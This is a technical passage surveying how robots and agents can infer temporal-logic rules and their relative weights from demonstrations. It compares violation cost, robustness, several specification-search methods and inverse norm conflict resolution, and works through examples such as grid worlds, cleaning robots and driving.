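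Robustness also distinguishes between trajectories that obey the rule. A robot that never comes closer than 3 metres scores 2 and one that never comes closer than 1.1 metres scores 0.1, while both have a violation cost of zero. But robustness needs a quantity to measure. A patient either has consented or has not, so for the caregiving robot's rule it could add nothing to the yes-or-no verdict. Robustness values for different rules also come in different units, such as metres and kilometres per hour, so they need a common scale before they can be added, whereas violation cost is always in time steps.

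Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, show why the margin alone is a poor guide for an autonomous car. The car must leave its lane to pass a broken-down vehicle. Two of the possible paths have the same robustness because they cross the lane boundary by the same maximum distance, even though only one returns to the lane afterwards. Researchers also use a time version of robustness, which *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications* (2021) discusses alongside the spatial kind. It is based on how long a statement stays true or false, so it ignores how far the car strays.

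Halder and colleagues combine depth and duration. For each moment of a violation, their measure is the largest sum, at any point from then on, of the violation's depth and its duration up to that point. Duration is expressed as a fraction of the planning period and multiplied by a weight w. In the example, the hovering lasts three steps beyond its first, out of a planning period of five, so it scores 0.1 + 0.6w. The dart scores 0.8. The two are equally bad at w ≈ 1.17, and above that the hovering is worse. In choosing w, the designer therefore has to decide how much time inside the limit is as bad as a given depth of violation.

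Another option is to average over time, as in *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019). Halder and colleagues accept averaging for simple "always" rules but object to it for rules joined by "and". With one averaging measure, if one rule is broken by 100 and another is met by 0.1, the combined score is about −50, only half the size of the violation.

### Grave acts and long lapses

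Violation cost treats a violation as worse the longer it lasts, an assumption that Kasenberg and Scheutz themselves doubt. The hospital robot with the sedative showed how this can go wrong, and the problem also arises within a single norm. Under the rule G ¬*touchingPerson* at γ = 0.99, a robot that slaps a patient at step 0 breaks the rule for one step, at a cost of 1. A robot that stands in a crowded lift with its arm against somebody's coat for 30 steps has a cost of about 26. Raising the norm's weight doesn't help, because the weight multiplies both costs.

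The simplest fix is to split the rule. If the vocabulary includes *strikingPerson* as well as *touchingPerson*, the designer can add a second norm against striking with a much larger weight, but only if someone has thought of the difference beforehand. If the robot can measure force, a force limit with a robustness score would rank the slap as far worse without a second norm.

Kasenberg and Scheutz expected their approach to work with other notions of cost, and Kasenberg and colleagues later tried one in their work on justifying an agent's decisions. The cost of a rule is the number of objects for which the agent breaks it, regardless of how long it does so. Their example is a robot sent to buy a pair of glasses and a watch when it can afford only one of them. Each unpaid item it takes from the shop adds 1 to the cost, whatever the item is worth. Each rule has a weight and a priority. Rules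 with the same priority can be traded off against each other, but no gain on a lower-priority rule can justify breaking a higher-priority one. The rule against shoplifting has the higher priority, so the robot buys the glasses and leaves the watch.

Strict priorities can also give too much importance to tiny differences. If two paths break the top rule by 3.005 and 3.006, the first ranks higher, even if it breaks the next rule by 100 and the second breaks it by only 2. Halder and colleagues avoid this by sorting violations into a few levels of severity before comparing them. Going 0.5 or 1 km/h over a speed limit might count as the same level, and 10 km/h over as a higher one. In the example of the broken-down vehicle, the rules in order of priority are to avoid a collision, to make progress and to stay in the lane. The best path, with levels 0, 1 and 1, passes the vehicle and soon returns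 to its lane. A path that never leaves the lane but makes little progress has levels 0, 5 and 0, and one that ends in a collision comes last with 1, 4 and 0. With this method, the ranking can depend heavily on where the boundaries between levels are set. If two paths fall within the same level on the top rule, the one that was slightly worse on that rule can still rank higher because it does better on a lower rule.

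A designer can write into the rule itself how much of a lapse to tolerate. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) adds an operator for conditions that must hold for a total amount of time within a window, with interruptions allowed. One of its examples requires a signal to be above 1 for at least four of the seven steps from 2 to 8. With this operator, a rule could let a robot brush against people for a few steps in every minute and treat only longer total contact as a violation.

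These changes leave the question of discounting open. Kasenberg and Scheutz discount future violations so that the cost of an endless violation stays finite, but they consider it debatable whether a wrong matters less because it happens later. At γ = 0.99, an agent that has to break a norm once can cut the cost by about 40% just by waiting 50 steps. They also consider stopping the count at a fixed time, which would be similarly short-sighted, and using the average cost per step over an infinite future. That average is zero for any violation that eventually stops, including the slap.

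## Searching for the rules in demonstrations

A violation cost measures behaviour against a given rule. An apprentice without a rule has to search for one among all the formulas its propositions allow, and the number of formulas grows exponentially with their length. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) look for a short formula that the demonstrations satisfy, or nearly satisfy, and that random behaviour in the same MDP violates.

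Without the comparison with random behaviour, the best answer would always be G ⊤, "always true". It has only two symbols, and its violation cost is zero on any demonstration because no trajectory can violate it. "The vacuum cleaner is never on the ceiling" would also have zero cost. Neither formula is informative about the demonstrator. A robot that picks its actions at random satisfies both too, so subtracting the random robot's cost leaves them with a score of zero, and any rule that the demonstrator follows better than chance will beat them.

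### Outcomes and attempts

Kasenberg and Scheutz define two scores. The state-based score uses only the states that the demonstrator visited. For m demonstrations τ₁, …, τₘ, it is

Obj(φ) = Viol_φ(τ₁) + … + Viol_φ(τₘ) − m · Viol_φ(random),

where the last term is the expected violation cost of acting at random from the start. Lower is better. If three demonstrations cost 20 each and a random robot's expected cost is 80, the score is 60 − 240 = −180.

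This score is flawed because bad luck counts against the rule. Someone who calls a busy helpline all day without getting through leaves the same record of outcomes as someone who never calls.

The action-based score uses the demonstrator's choices instead. The choice of steps to keep and suspend with the lowest violation cost assigns an automaton state to every recorded step, so the apprentice can list the actions the demonstrator took in each state of the product MDP. It then builds a policy that picks at random among the recorded actions in states that have them, and among all available actions elsewhere. The score is the expected violation cost of this policy minus that of the random policy. It therefore reflects every outcome the demonstrator's choices could have led to, including those that never occurred in the recording.

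Whichever score they use, Kasenberg and Scheutz also count the formula's symbols, so G *roomClean* has length 2 and G F *roomClean* has length 3. They keep the two numbers separate and select the Pareto-efficient formulas, those that no other formula beats on both explanation and brevity. The system's designer then chooses among them.

Kasenberg and Scheutz search for these formulas with genetic programming, which treats each formula as a tree of symbols. A run starts with a population of 100 formulas. In each generation, the program swaps branches between formulas, makes random changes, and keeps the candidates that do best on the two objectives. Each run lasted 50 generations, and they repeated it 20 times for each score in each test domain.

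The search covered only formulas that begin with G. This suits rules that apply at all times but excludes some ordinary ones, such as the corridor rule ¬*inside* U *doorOpen*, which applies once, from the start of the day. With a G in front, the rule would apply again at every step, and a robot already working in the room would break it as soon as the door closed.

### Two small experiments

The SlimChance domain has a good state, a bad state and two actions, trying and not trying. Trying leads to the good state with probability 0.01 and otherwise to the bad state, and not trying always leads to the bad state. The demonstrator followed the rule G *good*, so it tried at every step. In three demonstrations of ten steps each, it reached the good state once.

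With the state-based score, Kasenberg and Scheutz recovered the true rule in only two of the 20 runs. In most runs the only efficient formula was G ⊥ ("always false"), which nothing can satisfy. When the good state almost never appears, the true rule and G ⊥ both require leaving out nearly every step, so their scores are nearly equal. Both formulas have two symbols, so their lengths don't distinguish them either.

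With the action-based score, the true rule was among the efficient formulas in all 20 runs. The margin was small, because a demonstrator that always tries is in the good state about 1% of the time and a random agent about 0.5%. At γ = 0.99, this difference adds up to about half a step over an endless run, and the reported score was −0.46. A longer formula, G(*good* ∨ X *good*), which allows a bad step if a good one follows, scored −0.94 in five of the runs. It scores about twice as well because each visit to the good state also makes the bad step before it acceptable. So even with this score, the true rule was the shortest formula in the apprentice's list but not the one with the best score.

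The other domain, CleaningWorld, is the vacuum cleaner example from the opening section. It has 77 states and five actions. The demonstrator followed G((X *vacuum*) U *roomClean*), which requires it to vacuum at every next step until the room is clean. The domain is deterministic, so the three demonstrations were identical. The apprentice never recovered this rule with either score, although the search generated it.

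| Formula | Symbols | State-based score | Action-based score |
|---|---|---|---|
| G *roomClean* | 2 | −208.70 | −72.74 |
| G F *roomClean* | 3 | −216.91 | −75.16 |
| G((X *vacuum*) U *roomClean*), the true rule | 5 | −215.79 | −75.11 |

G F *roomClean* is shorter than the true rule and scores slightly better, so the search dropped the true rule. Kasenberg and Scheutz argue that the simpler formulas describe the behaviour better, because they are shorter and produce the same trajectories. Their argument is fair for this MDP, where vacuuming is the only way to get a clean room, but it would not hold in a house where the robot could also wait for somebody else to clean.

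The scores also depend heavily on what the apprentice assumes happens after the recording stops. The room is never clean during the ten recorded actions, but G F *roomClean* still scores well on the states alone because the recording ends with one unit of dirt and a charged battery. From there, even a robot acting at random has a reasonable chance of finishing the cleaning. From the initial five units, it will usually run out of battery first.

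The method is also slow. A SlimChance run took about three minutes with the state-based score and six with the action-based one, though the domain has only two states. In CleaningWorld the averages were about 5 hours 20 minutes and 9 hours 9 minutes, respectively. Every candidate needs its own automaton and product MDP, and each pass of the cost update takes time quadratic in the number of states. Kasenberg and Scheutz call the approach intractable for much larger problems. They suggest that a search using the meaning of formulas, not just their symbols, might be faster. But genetic search is still used, for instance in ILCL, which looks for a formula to go with a known reward.

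### Searching by probability

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, keep the comparison with random behaviour but replace the violation cost with a probability. Their demonstrations all have the same fixed length, and each one either satisfies a candidate rule or does not. Suppose a fraction p of the demonstrations satisfies the rule, and random actions satisfy it with probability r. If p is at least r, the rule's score is

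p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)),

and otherwise it is zero. The score is the information gain over random actions, and it comes from a maximum-entropy model, one that commits to nothing about the demonstrator beyond how often it satisfies the rule. If all rules are equally likely beforehand, the probability of a rule given the demonstrations is roughly proportional to the exponential of its score times the number of demonstrations.

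| Candidate, with five demonstrations | Demonstrations that satisfy it | Random satisfaction r | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always true | 5 | 100% | 0 |
| A loose rule | 5 | 50% | 0.69 |
| A strict rule, broken once | 4 | 10% | 1.36 |
| A strict rule, never broken | 5 | 10% | 2.30 |

In this example, the strict rule is still about 28 times as probable as the loose rule, even though the demonstrator broke the strict rule once and never broke the loose one. The method therefore tolerates a failed demonstration but not a small lapse in every demonstration, because it checks only whether each one satisfies the rule. Violation cost is thus better suited to the nearly spotless cleaner from the previous section.

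Computing r is the slowest step, and Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues avoid most of that work. If one rule implies another and exactly the same demonstrations satisfy both, the stricter rule has the lower r and so the higher score. Their program therefore orders the candidates by implication, from "always false" to "always true", and searches from the bottom up. It computes r for a rule only if more demonstrations satisfy it than satisfy any rule immediately below it.

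They tested this on a robot in a grid of coloured tiles. The robot already had the rule that it must reach a yellow recharging tile and never touch red lava. A human operator gave five demonstrations to add the rule that, after stepping in blue water, the robot must dry itself on a brown tile before it recharges. The program computed r for 172 of the 930 candidates and recovered the drying rule exactly in about 95 seconds. Both rules are formulas, so they can be joined with a single "and".

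The 95 seconds can't be compared directly with Kasenberg and Scheutz's nine hours. For the 95-second search, the researchers wrote the grammar that generated the 930 candidates, so they knew it contained the answer, and they worked out the implications between candidates beforehand. Later, *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) used a compact encoding of the MDP unrolled over time to cut the running time from exponential to polynomial in the length of the demonstrations. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (2021) handles a possibly infinite list of candidates by turning the search into a series of smaller problems, such as finding a small automaton that agrees with a set of labelled examples.

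### Searching among templates

In 2018 Shah, Kamath and colleagues, in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, narrowed the search by allowing only three kinds of clause, which they join with "and":

- something must always hold, such as staying out of a no-fly zone;
- a subtask must eventually be complete;
- one subtask must not be complete until another is.

The corridor rule fits the last template. The caregiving robot's consent rule, which switches on and off repeatedly, does not fit any of them.

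Within these templates, finding a formula means deciding which clauses to include. Shah and colleagues start with a probability for each combination and update it on the demonstrations, without needing an MDP. They reason that N clauses can be true or false in 2ᴺ ways, so a demonstration that satisfies all of them is stronger evidence when N is large. Each satisfying demonstration therefore doubles the odds in favour of a formula with one more clause, and five raise them by a factor of 32. A demonstration that violates the formula cancels about four that satisfy it. The program draws 10,000 sample formulas and returns a probability for each, so it can also estimate how likely a new attempt at the task is to be acceptable.

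Among formulas that fit the demonstrations, this favors those with more clauses, the reverse of Kasenberg and Scheutz's preference. It can therefore mistake habits for rules. If everyone demonstrating how to lay a table happens to put the fork down before the spoon, each demonstration adds evidence for that order. Shah and colleagues call such clauses "extra" and point out that they constrain the robot more than necessary without making it do anything wrong. That holds when the robot can reach the forks first, but the required order could make the task impossible in a kitchen where the spoons are on top of the forks.

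Shah and colleagues report over 90% similarity between the inferred and true formulas on a synthetic navigation task and a real table-setting task, measured by the share of clauses the formulas have in common. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to learn from unacceptable examples as well, and applied it to combat flying exercises with many aircraft. Its judgments of whether a mission had succeeded agreed well with those of an expert acting as commander. The method uses only states, not actions, so it would have the same difficulty with SlimChance as the state-based score.

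### Learning from good examples alone

Unacceptable examples may be unavailable because they are too dangerous to record, such as a self-driving car hitting pedestrians. The random robot may also be unavailable, since the apprentice may have no model of the system. In *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022) learn from acceptable traces only. They work mainly with LTL on finite traces, a version of the logic that evaluates a sequence when it ends, so they need no assumption about what happens afterward.

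Because "always true" fits every set of acceptable traces, Roy and colleagues look for the formula that fits the examples and allows as little else as possible. They also limit the formula's length, since otherwise the strictest formula that fits would be a long one that lists the examples and forbids everything else. There may be several strictest formulas within the limit, because two formulas can each allow something the other forbids. The algorithm returns one of these strictest formulas.

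The length limit thus determines how far the apprentice generalises, and the user has to choose it. Because the formula must fit every example, one careless demonstration can rule out the correct one. However, the method needs neither transition probabilities nor a list of implications, which Roy and colleagues consider a possible bottleneck for the approach of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues. The main contribution of Roy and colleagues is a faster algorithm, which encodes part of the comparison between formulas as a logic puzzle for a standard solver. It was on average three times as fast as one that relies on generating counterexamples.

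| Search | What it needs besides demonstrations | Why "always true" loses | Can the demonstrator slip? | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kasenberg and Scheutz | An MDP with transition probabilities | Random behaviour satisfies it too | Yes, at a cost per step | Several formulas of different lengths |
| Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues | The same, plus candidates and their implications | Random behaviour satisfies it too | Yes, in some demonstrations | The most probable candidate |
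| Shah and colleagues | Lists of possible subtasks and constraints | Formulas with more clauses gain more from each success | Yes, with a heavy penalty | A probability for each formula |
| Roy and colleagues | A limit on length | It allows too much | No | One of the strictest short formulas |

### Recent work: automata and questions

Some researchers learn an automaton directly instead of searching for a formula. In *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2025) learn an automaton with a probability on each transition. They argue that templates restrict what a robot can learn, that searching over all combinations of formulas is slow, and that a planner usually has to convert the formula to a potentially very large automaton anyway. Their example is an underwater vehicle that must visit a shipwreck and a school of fish, in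 either order, while avoiding coral.

They enforce the safety rules throughout learning, so the finished automaton contains no unsafe behaviour even if the demonstrations suggest some. They then treat the probabilities as a measure of the demonstrator's preferences, which a planner weighs against the robot's own costs, such as energy. Here the person supplies the hard rules and the learner learns the task, the reverse of what Kasenberg and Scheutz set out to do. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (2026) keeps formulas as the output and addresses uncertain demonstrations.

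Other approaches let the apprentice ask questions. In 2017 Kasenberg and Scheutz suggested that an apprentice could present the demonstrator with altered environments and watch what it does there. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, use a simpler kind of question. Their program shows a human teacher a short sequence of events, and the teacher labels it acceptable or unacceptable. Most earlier active learners required the teacher to judge whether a formula was right and produce a counterexample if it was not.

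The program begins with ten labelled traces. It lists every formula up to a certain size and keeps those that agree with all the labels. It takes a shortest one as its hypothesis, picks a rival from the rest, and looks for a trace that one accepts and the other rejects. The teacher labels this trace, and the program drops every candidate that disagrees with the label, including one of the two formulas. If no such trace exists, the two formulas mean the same thing, and the program discards the rival without asking the teacher. It stops when no rivals remain.

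Roy and Huang's example is a robot that must follow every pickup with a delivery before it picks up anything else. At one point the hypothesis requires only that each pickup has a later delivery. The program presents the trace "pickup, pickup, deliver", and the teacher rejects it, which rules out the hypothesis. Demonstrations alone might never have excluded this hypothesis, because a demonstrator who follows the rule would never make two pickups in a row.

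In tests on 36 target formulas, the program found the target or an equivalent formula in every run. Including the ten initial labels, it needed an average of 16.2 labels when any trace was possible and 12.5 when the traces had to be feasible in a particular environment. Targets of size 7, the largest, took about eight seconds each, with up to 5.1 million candidates in the list.

These results depend on favourable assumptions. The search limit was always one more than the target's true size, which a real user would not know. Raising the limit by one for a target of size 7 produced 31.4 million formulas and took 70 seconds and 3.4 gigabytes of memory, so a rule as long as the caregiving robot's is far too long for this search to find. The teacher was a program that never made a mistake. One wrong label would permanently remove the true formula, and Roy and Huang leave noisy labels and human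 teachers to future work.

They also tested hints in ordinary language, such as "every pickup must be followed by a delivery". When the program used correct hints to narrow the list, it needed up to 16% fewer labels. Incorrect hints about the general type of rule, used the same way, cut its success from 100 to 74 runs out of 100 on free traces, and from 80 to 43 out of 80 in environments. When the program used hints only to decide which rivals to compare first, wrong hints did no harm as long as it still compared all the rivals. That design seems safer when hints come from a source that can be wrong, such as a language model. Roy and Huang propose that a language model could translate the teacher's hints into formulas, but they assume correct translations and do not test any model.

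### Signs of a failed search

Vacuous formulas are the easiest failure to spot. "Always false" in SlimChance is one, but a conditional rule can be vacuous less obviously. Suppose an apprentice proposes that the robot warns someone whenever there is broken glass. If no demonstration contains broken glass, they all satisfy the rule. If the demonstrator was careful and a random robot breaks things, the rule even scores better than chance, although nobody has seen the demonstrator give a warning. The shorter rule "never any broken glass" should beat it, but a designer can also check directly whether each learned rule's condition ever came true.

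Overfitted formulas have parts that contribute nothing. In CleaningWorld, two of the longer formulas that Kasenberg and Scheutz list are equivalent to G F *roomClean*. One of them, G(F(*undock* U *roomClean*)), holds exactly when the room is clean again and again, whatever the robot does about undocking. Its score is better by 0.0003, a difference that can only come from how the program computed the cost, but it was enough to make the formula count as efficient in two runs. A reader who did not work through the logic might conclude that undocking mattered. Roy and Huang's equivalence check would remove such duplicates, which are common. In their environments, the program discarded about 300 rival formulas per run because they were equivalent to the hypothesis.

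Many of those rival formulas are equivalent only in the environment at hand. In a simulated taxi, "eventually deliver the passenger" and "pick up the passenger and then deliver them" agree on every feasible trace, because delivery requires a pickup. The apprentice can return either, and the difference will appear only if someone applies the rule in an environment where passengers can arrive another way. Random testing does not reliably catch wrong formulas. When Roy and Huang let the program stop after comparing only three rivals, it ended with a wrong formula in 135 environment runs. Three hundred random test traces exposed 21 of them. The undetected formulas gave the wrong verdict on at most an estimated 0.2% of random traces.

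A missing proposition is harder to notice, because the search still returns a formula. If the corridor robot's apprentice has no proposition for the open door but has one for the time of day, it may learn that the robot never enters before nine o'clock, which will be nearly right as long as the first occupant arrives at nine. A teacher can expose the gap by accepting one trace and rejecting another with the same labels at every step. No formula over the current propositions can then be correct, and someone has to add a proposition. Demonstrations alone include no rejected traces, so the designer has only weaker signs, such as a best formula that barely beats random behaviour or one that refers to things with no plausible connection to the task.

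## Estimating how much each rule weighs

When rules conflict, an agent needs to know how much each one weighs. For example, an agent that should reach a place quickly and keep out of a bad area must know how many steps of delay to accept to avoid one step in the bad area. Kasenberg and Scheutz estimate these weights from behaviour with an algorithm they call inverse norm conflict resolution. It takes a list of norms, an MDP and some trajectories, assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally for some set of weights, and searches for the weights whose optimal behaviour comes closest to the demonstrations.

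### From trajectories to weights

The algorithm first builds the product MDP and turns the trajectories into an observed policy, as for the action-based score in the previous section. In each product state that the demonstrator visited, this policy gives equal probability to each action recorded there. An action that the demonstrator took once therefore counts as much as one it took ninety-nine times, even if the single action was a mistake. Kasenberg and Scheutz justify this by assuming that whatever an optimal demonstrator does must be permissible.

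For a candidate weight vector w, the algorithm computes Viol(s, a) for each product state s and action a. This is a list of expected violation costs, one per norm, for taking action a and acting optimally for w afterwards. The weighted sum w·Viol(s, a) is the total cost of the action, and it defines a softened version of the optimal policy:

π_w(a | s) = exp(−β w·Viol(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(−β w·Viol(s, b)).

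Actions with lower costs get higher probabilities, and the policy approaches the optimal one as the constant β grows. Kasenberg and Scheutz need this softened policy because the exact optimal policy jumps from one action to another as the weights change, which leaves no gradient to follow. The exact policy also gives some actions zero probability, which makes the comparison in the next step undefined.

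The comparison uses relative entropy, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In each state it is

D(s) = Σₐ π°(a | s) ln(π°(a | s) / π_w(a | s)),

where π° is the observed policy. If the demonstrator always took the same action in a state, D is just minus the logarithm of the probability that the softened policy gives that action: about 0.01 if the probability is 99%, and 4.6 if it is 1%. The quantity to minimise is the expected discounted sum of D along the observed policy, starting from the initial state. States that the demonstrator never visited add nothing.

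The algorithm then adjusts the weights by gradient descent. In each state, the approximate gradient is

β (Σₐ π°(a | s) Viol(s, a) − Σₐ π_w(a | s) Viol(s, a)).

The algorithm lowers a norm's weight if the demonstrator's actions violate the norm more than the softened policy's actions do, and raises it if they violate the norm less. After each step, it moves the weights to the nearest vector that has no negative entries and sums to one. It can fix the sum because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change the optimal behaviour.

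The gradient is approximate because it treats Viol as fixed, although changing the weights can change how the agent would act later and so which norms it would violate. Kasenberg and Scheutz report that the approximation works well in practice. This is plausible because a small change in the weights usually leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so the violation costs stay the same and the missing term is zero except at the points where the optimal policy switches. To save time, the algorithm also updates the violation costs only once between gradient steps, so its early steps rely on rough estimates of these costs.

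### The threshold worked by hand

The test domain is the nine-cell grid mentioned earlier. The agent starts at the bottom left, two moves below the good cell, with the bad cell in between. The norms G *goodCell* and G ¬*badCell* have weights w₁ and w₂.

If every move succeeds and γ = 0.9, we can compare the two routes by counting costs from the first move, since both start in the same cell. Going straight up puts the agent in the bad cell for one step, which violates both norms, and then in the good cell for ever, for a total cost of w₁ + w₂. The detour through the centre avoids the bad cell but spends three steps outside the good one, for a total cost of (1 + 0.9 + 0.81)w₁ = 2.71w₁. The direct route is therefore better when w₂ is less than 1.71w₁.

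When the weights sum to one, the direct path always has a cost of 1 and the border is at w₁ ≈ 0.369. The table shows how the softened policy behaves on either side of the border at β = 150, the value Kasenberg and Scheutz used.

| w₁ | Cost of the direct path | Cost of the detour | Chance that the softened policy goes up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.81 | almost 0 |
| 0.36 | 1 | 0.98 | 2.5% |
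| 0.38 | 1 | 1.03 | 98.9% |
| 0.50 | 1 | 1.36 | almost 100% |
| 0.668 | 1 | 1.81 | almost 100% |

Near the border, changing the weight by 0.02 reverses the policy. Between 0.5 and 0.668, changing it has no visible effect, so an apprentice cannot distinguish these weights by observing the agent go straight up.

The grid in the experiment is slippery, so a move succeeds only 80% of the time. Otherwise the agent moves in one of the other three directions, or stays in place if a wall blocks it. The first border shifts only a little, from 1.71 to about 1.82. Kasenberg and Scheutz do not state the discount factor for this grid, so the shift may come from discounting as well as slipping.

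Slipping also creates two more borders. Without slipping, an agent that takes the detour never enters the bad cell, so raising w₂ further changes nothing. On the slippery grid, an agent in the centre may slide left into the bad cell, so at around w₂ = 9.5w₁ it starts to go round by the right-hand side. The good cell is also risky because the bad cell lies directly below it. If the three wrong directions are equally likely, an agent in the good cell has a 1 in 15 chance of falling into the bad one at each step, and once there, a 1 in 15 chance of staying for another step. Ignoring discounting, that makes one step in the bad cell for every 14 in the good one. Once w₂ exceeds about 14w₁, the good cell is no longer worth the risk, which is where Kasenberg and Scheutz place the last border.

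### What the apprentice recovered

Kasenberg and Scheutz chose one pair of weights from each of the four regimes and generated ten episodes of ten steps with their own planner. They gave the apprentice the two real norms and two distractors, G ¬*goodCell* and G *badCell*, which the demonstrator did not hold.

| Regime (w₂ / w₁) | Range of w₁, if w₁ + w₂ = 1 | Demonstrator's route | True w₁, w₂ | Recovered w₁, w₂, then the two distractors |
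|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.82 | Above 0.355 | Through the bad cell | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.668, 0.332, 0, 0 |
| 1.82 to 9.5 | 0.095 to 0.355 | Through the centre | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.324, 0.673, 0.002, 0 |
| 9.5 to 14 | 0.067 to 0.095 | Round the right-hand side | 0.08, 0.92 | 0.082, 0.898, 0, 0.019 |
| Above 14 | Below 0.067 | Ignores the good cell | 0.06, 0.94 | 0, 0.934, 0.066, 0 |

In the first three regimes, the recovered weights produce the same policy as the demonstrator's in all nine cells. In the first regime this includes the bottom-right cell, where the apprentice never saw the demonstrator act. The recovered weights fall in the correct regime but can differ from the true values. The third regime is narrow, so a weight of 0.08 was estimated as 0.082. The first covers almost two thirds of the possible values, and a weight of 0.5 was estimated as 0.668. The objective is nearly flat inside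 a wide regime, so the exact estimate probably depends on where the gradient descent starts and when it stops.

The cleaning robot that vacuumed up broken glass shows how wide such a range can be. Kasenberg and Scheutz gave it an injury weight of 40,000, but a weight of 300 would have led to the same choice. With that weight, leaving the glass for one step would add a penalty of at least 1 + 300 × 0.125 = 38.5, while delaying the damage to the robot, which has a penalty of 200, by one step would save only 2. An observer could therefore infer that the robot gives weight to preventing injuries, but not that it would accept enormous penalties to prevent one.

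The fourth regime went wrong in a more misleading way. Each distractor is the negation of a real norm, so every step violates exactly one of the pair, and their violation costs add up to 1/(1 − γ). Adding weight to a distractor therefore has the same effect on behaviour as removing that weight from the real norm. The demonstrator had a weight of 0.06 in favour of the good cell, and gave it up only because of the danger next to it. The recovered weights amount to −0.066, so an agent with those weights would prefer to stay out of the good cell. The resulting policy differs from the demonstrator's in four of the nine cells, although two of these are corners where both actions run into a wall and have the same effect. Kasenberg and Scheutz suspect that their choice of β was the cause, and report that a larger β with smaller gradient steps gives better results but converges more slowly.

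An error in the weights that stays within the correct regime doesn't change behavior on the grid, but it can elsewhere. Suppose the apprentice from the first regime moves to a building without slippery floors, where avoiding the bad area takes one extra step. At γ = 0.9, the detour is better if w₂ is above 0.9w₁. The demonstrator, whose weights are equal, would take the detour, but the apprentice, whose w₂ is about half its w₁, would walk straight through the bad area.

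### Choosing demonstrations that narrow the range

Each time the demonstrator takes action a when b was available, w·Viol(s, a) ≤ w·Viol(s, b), which restricts the weights to a half-space. IRL has the same geometry when the reward is a weighted sum of features. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defines a policy's behavioural equivalence class as the set of rewards under which it is optimal, and gives an algorithm that picks the most informative demonstrations for a teacher who already knows the weights. Researchers have since used these sets to explain robot policies to people. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024) describes how to select demonstrations that convey a trade-off, such as how heavily a robot's reward penalizes crossing mud, and *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) relies on the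 same constraints.

A demonstration in which the rules don't conflict can't rule out any ratio of their weights. If the agent can reach the good cell without going near the bad one, the same path is best for every ratio, so more recordings of it don't help the apprentice estimate the weights. The useful recordings come from situations where the demonstrator is close to choosing a different path.

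An apprentice that doesn't know the weights can look for that point by varying the conflict. On a grid without slips, with one bad cell on the direct path and γ = 0.9, a detour that is k steps longer is exactly as good as the direct path when w₂ = (0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ᵏ)w₁. The multiplier is 0.9 for one extra step, 1.71 for two, 3.10 for four and 5.13 for eight. If a demonstrator takes the detour when it adds two steps but the direct path when it adds four, its w₂ is between 1.71 and 3.10 times its w₁. A detour that adds three steps would then split that range.

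This method can only measure multipliers up to 9, the limit for an endless detour. A demonstrator with a stronger aversion always takes the detour. To measure a stronger aversion, the designer can make the violation uncertain. If the direct path has only a 1 in 10 chance of putting the agent in the bad cell, every border is ten times as high. This test is also more sensible for serious norms, because it shows which small risks the demonstrator accepts.

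Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest that an apprentice could pose such dilemmas itself, including ones in invented worlds with strange dynamics. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) develops a similar idea for rewards. To identify the reward quickly, the learner repeatedly chooses the environment in which the expert demonstrates next. Even unlimited demonstrations in one environment may not be enough to identify the reward. By varying the environment, the learner recovered the locations of all the goals and most of the lava squares in a test grid. Both approaches depend on the demonstrator making reliable choices. In a search like the one above, a single mistake near a border would make the apprentice search the wrong half of the range.

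The number of norms is a harder limit. The grid has nine cells and four norms, each with a two-state automaton, so there are up to 144 product states and 16 combinations of norms to keep or suspend at each step. With twenty such norms, there would be up to about 9.4 million states and a million combinations. Kasenberg and Scheutz consider the algorithm impractical for real systems until someone finds a faster way to resolve conflicts.

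### Weights from scores and rankings

Later methods avoid the product MDP by using robustness instead of violation cost. In *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic*, Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2021) have the user arrange the rules in a graph, with arrows from rules that must come first, such as hard safety limits, to rules that depend on them. A rule's weight is the number of rules minus the number that come before it in the graph. The method uses these weights to combine each demonstration's robustness scores into a rating, then builds a reward from the ratings.

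Arranging many rules by hand is laborious, so Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2022) learn the graph in *Learning Performance Graphs from Demonstrations via Task-Based Evaluations*. For each demonstration, their algorithm scores every rule on a common scale and draws an arrow from a higher-scoring rule to a lower-scoring one whenever the gap exceeds a threshold. It averages the arrows over all demonstrations and cancels opposing ones. If a driver scores 0.9 on keeping to the lane, 0.5 on speed and 0.2 on distance to the car in front, the rules get weights of 3, 2 and 1. The exponential scaling from the 2021 method turns these into shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

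These weights measure how well the demonstrator did on each rule, which can differ from how much the rule matters to the demonstrator. A driver on an empty road scores very well on distance to other cars without giving up anything, so that rule gets a heavy weight. The scores reflect priorities better when traffic forces a choice, for instance when a driver leaves the centre of the lane to keep clear of another car. Inverse norm conflict resolution avoids the empty-road problem by comparing the chosen action with the alternatives, but it needs a model of the environment.

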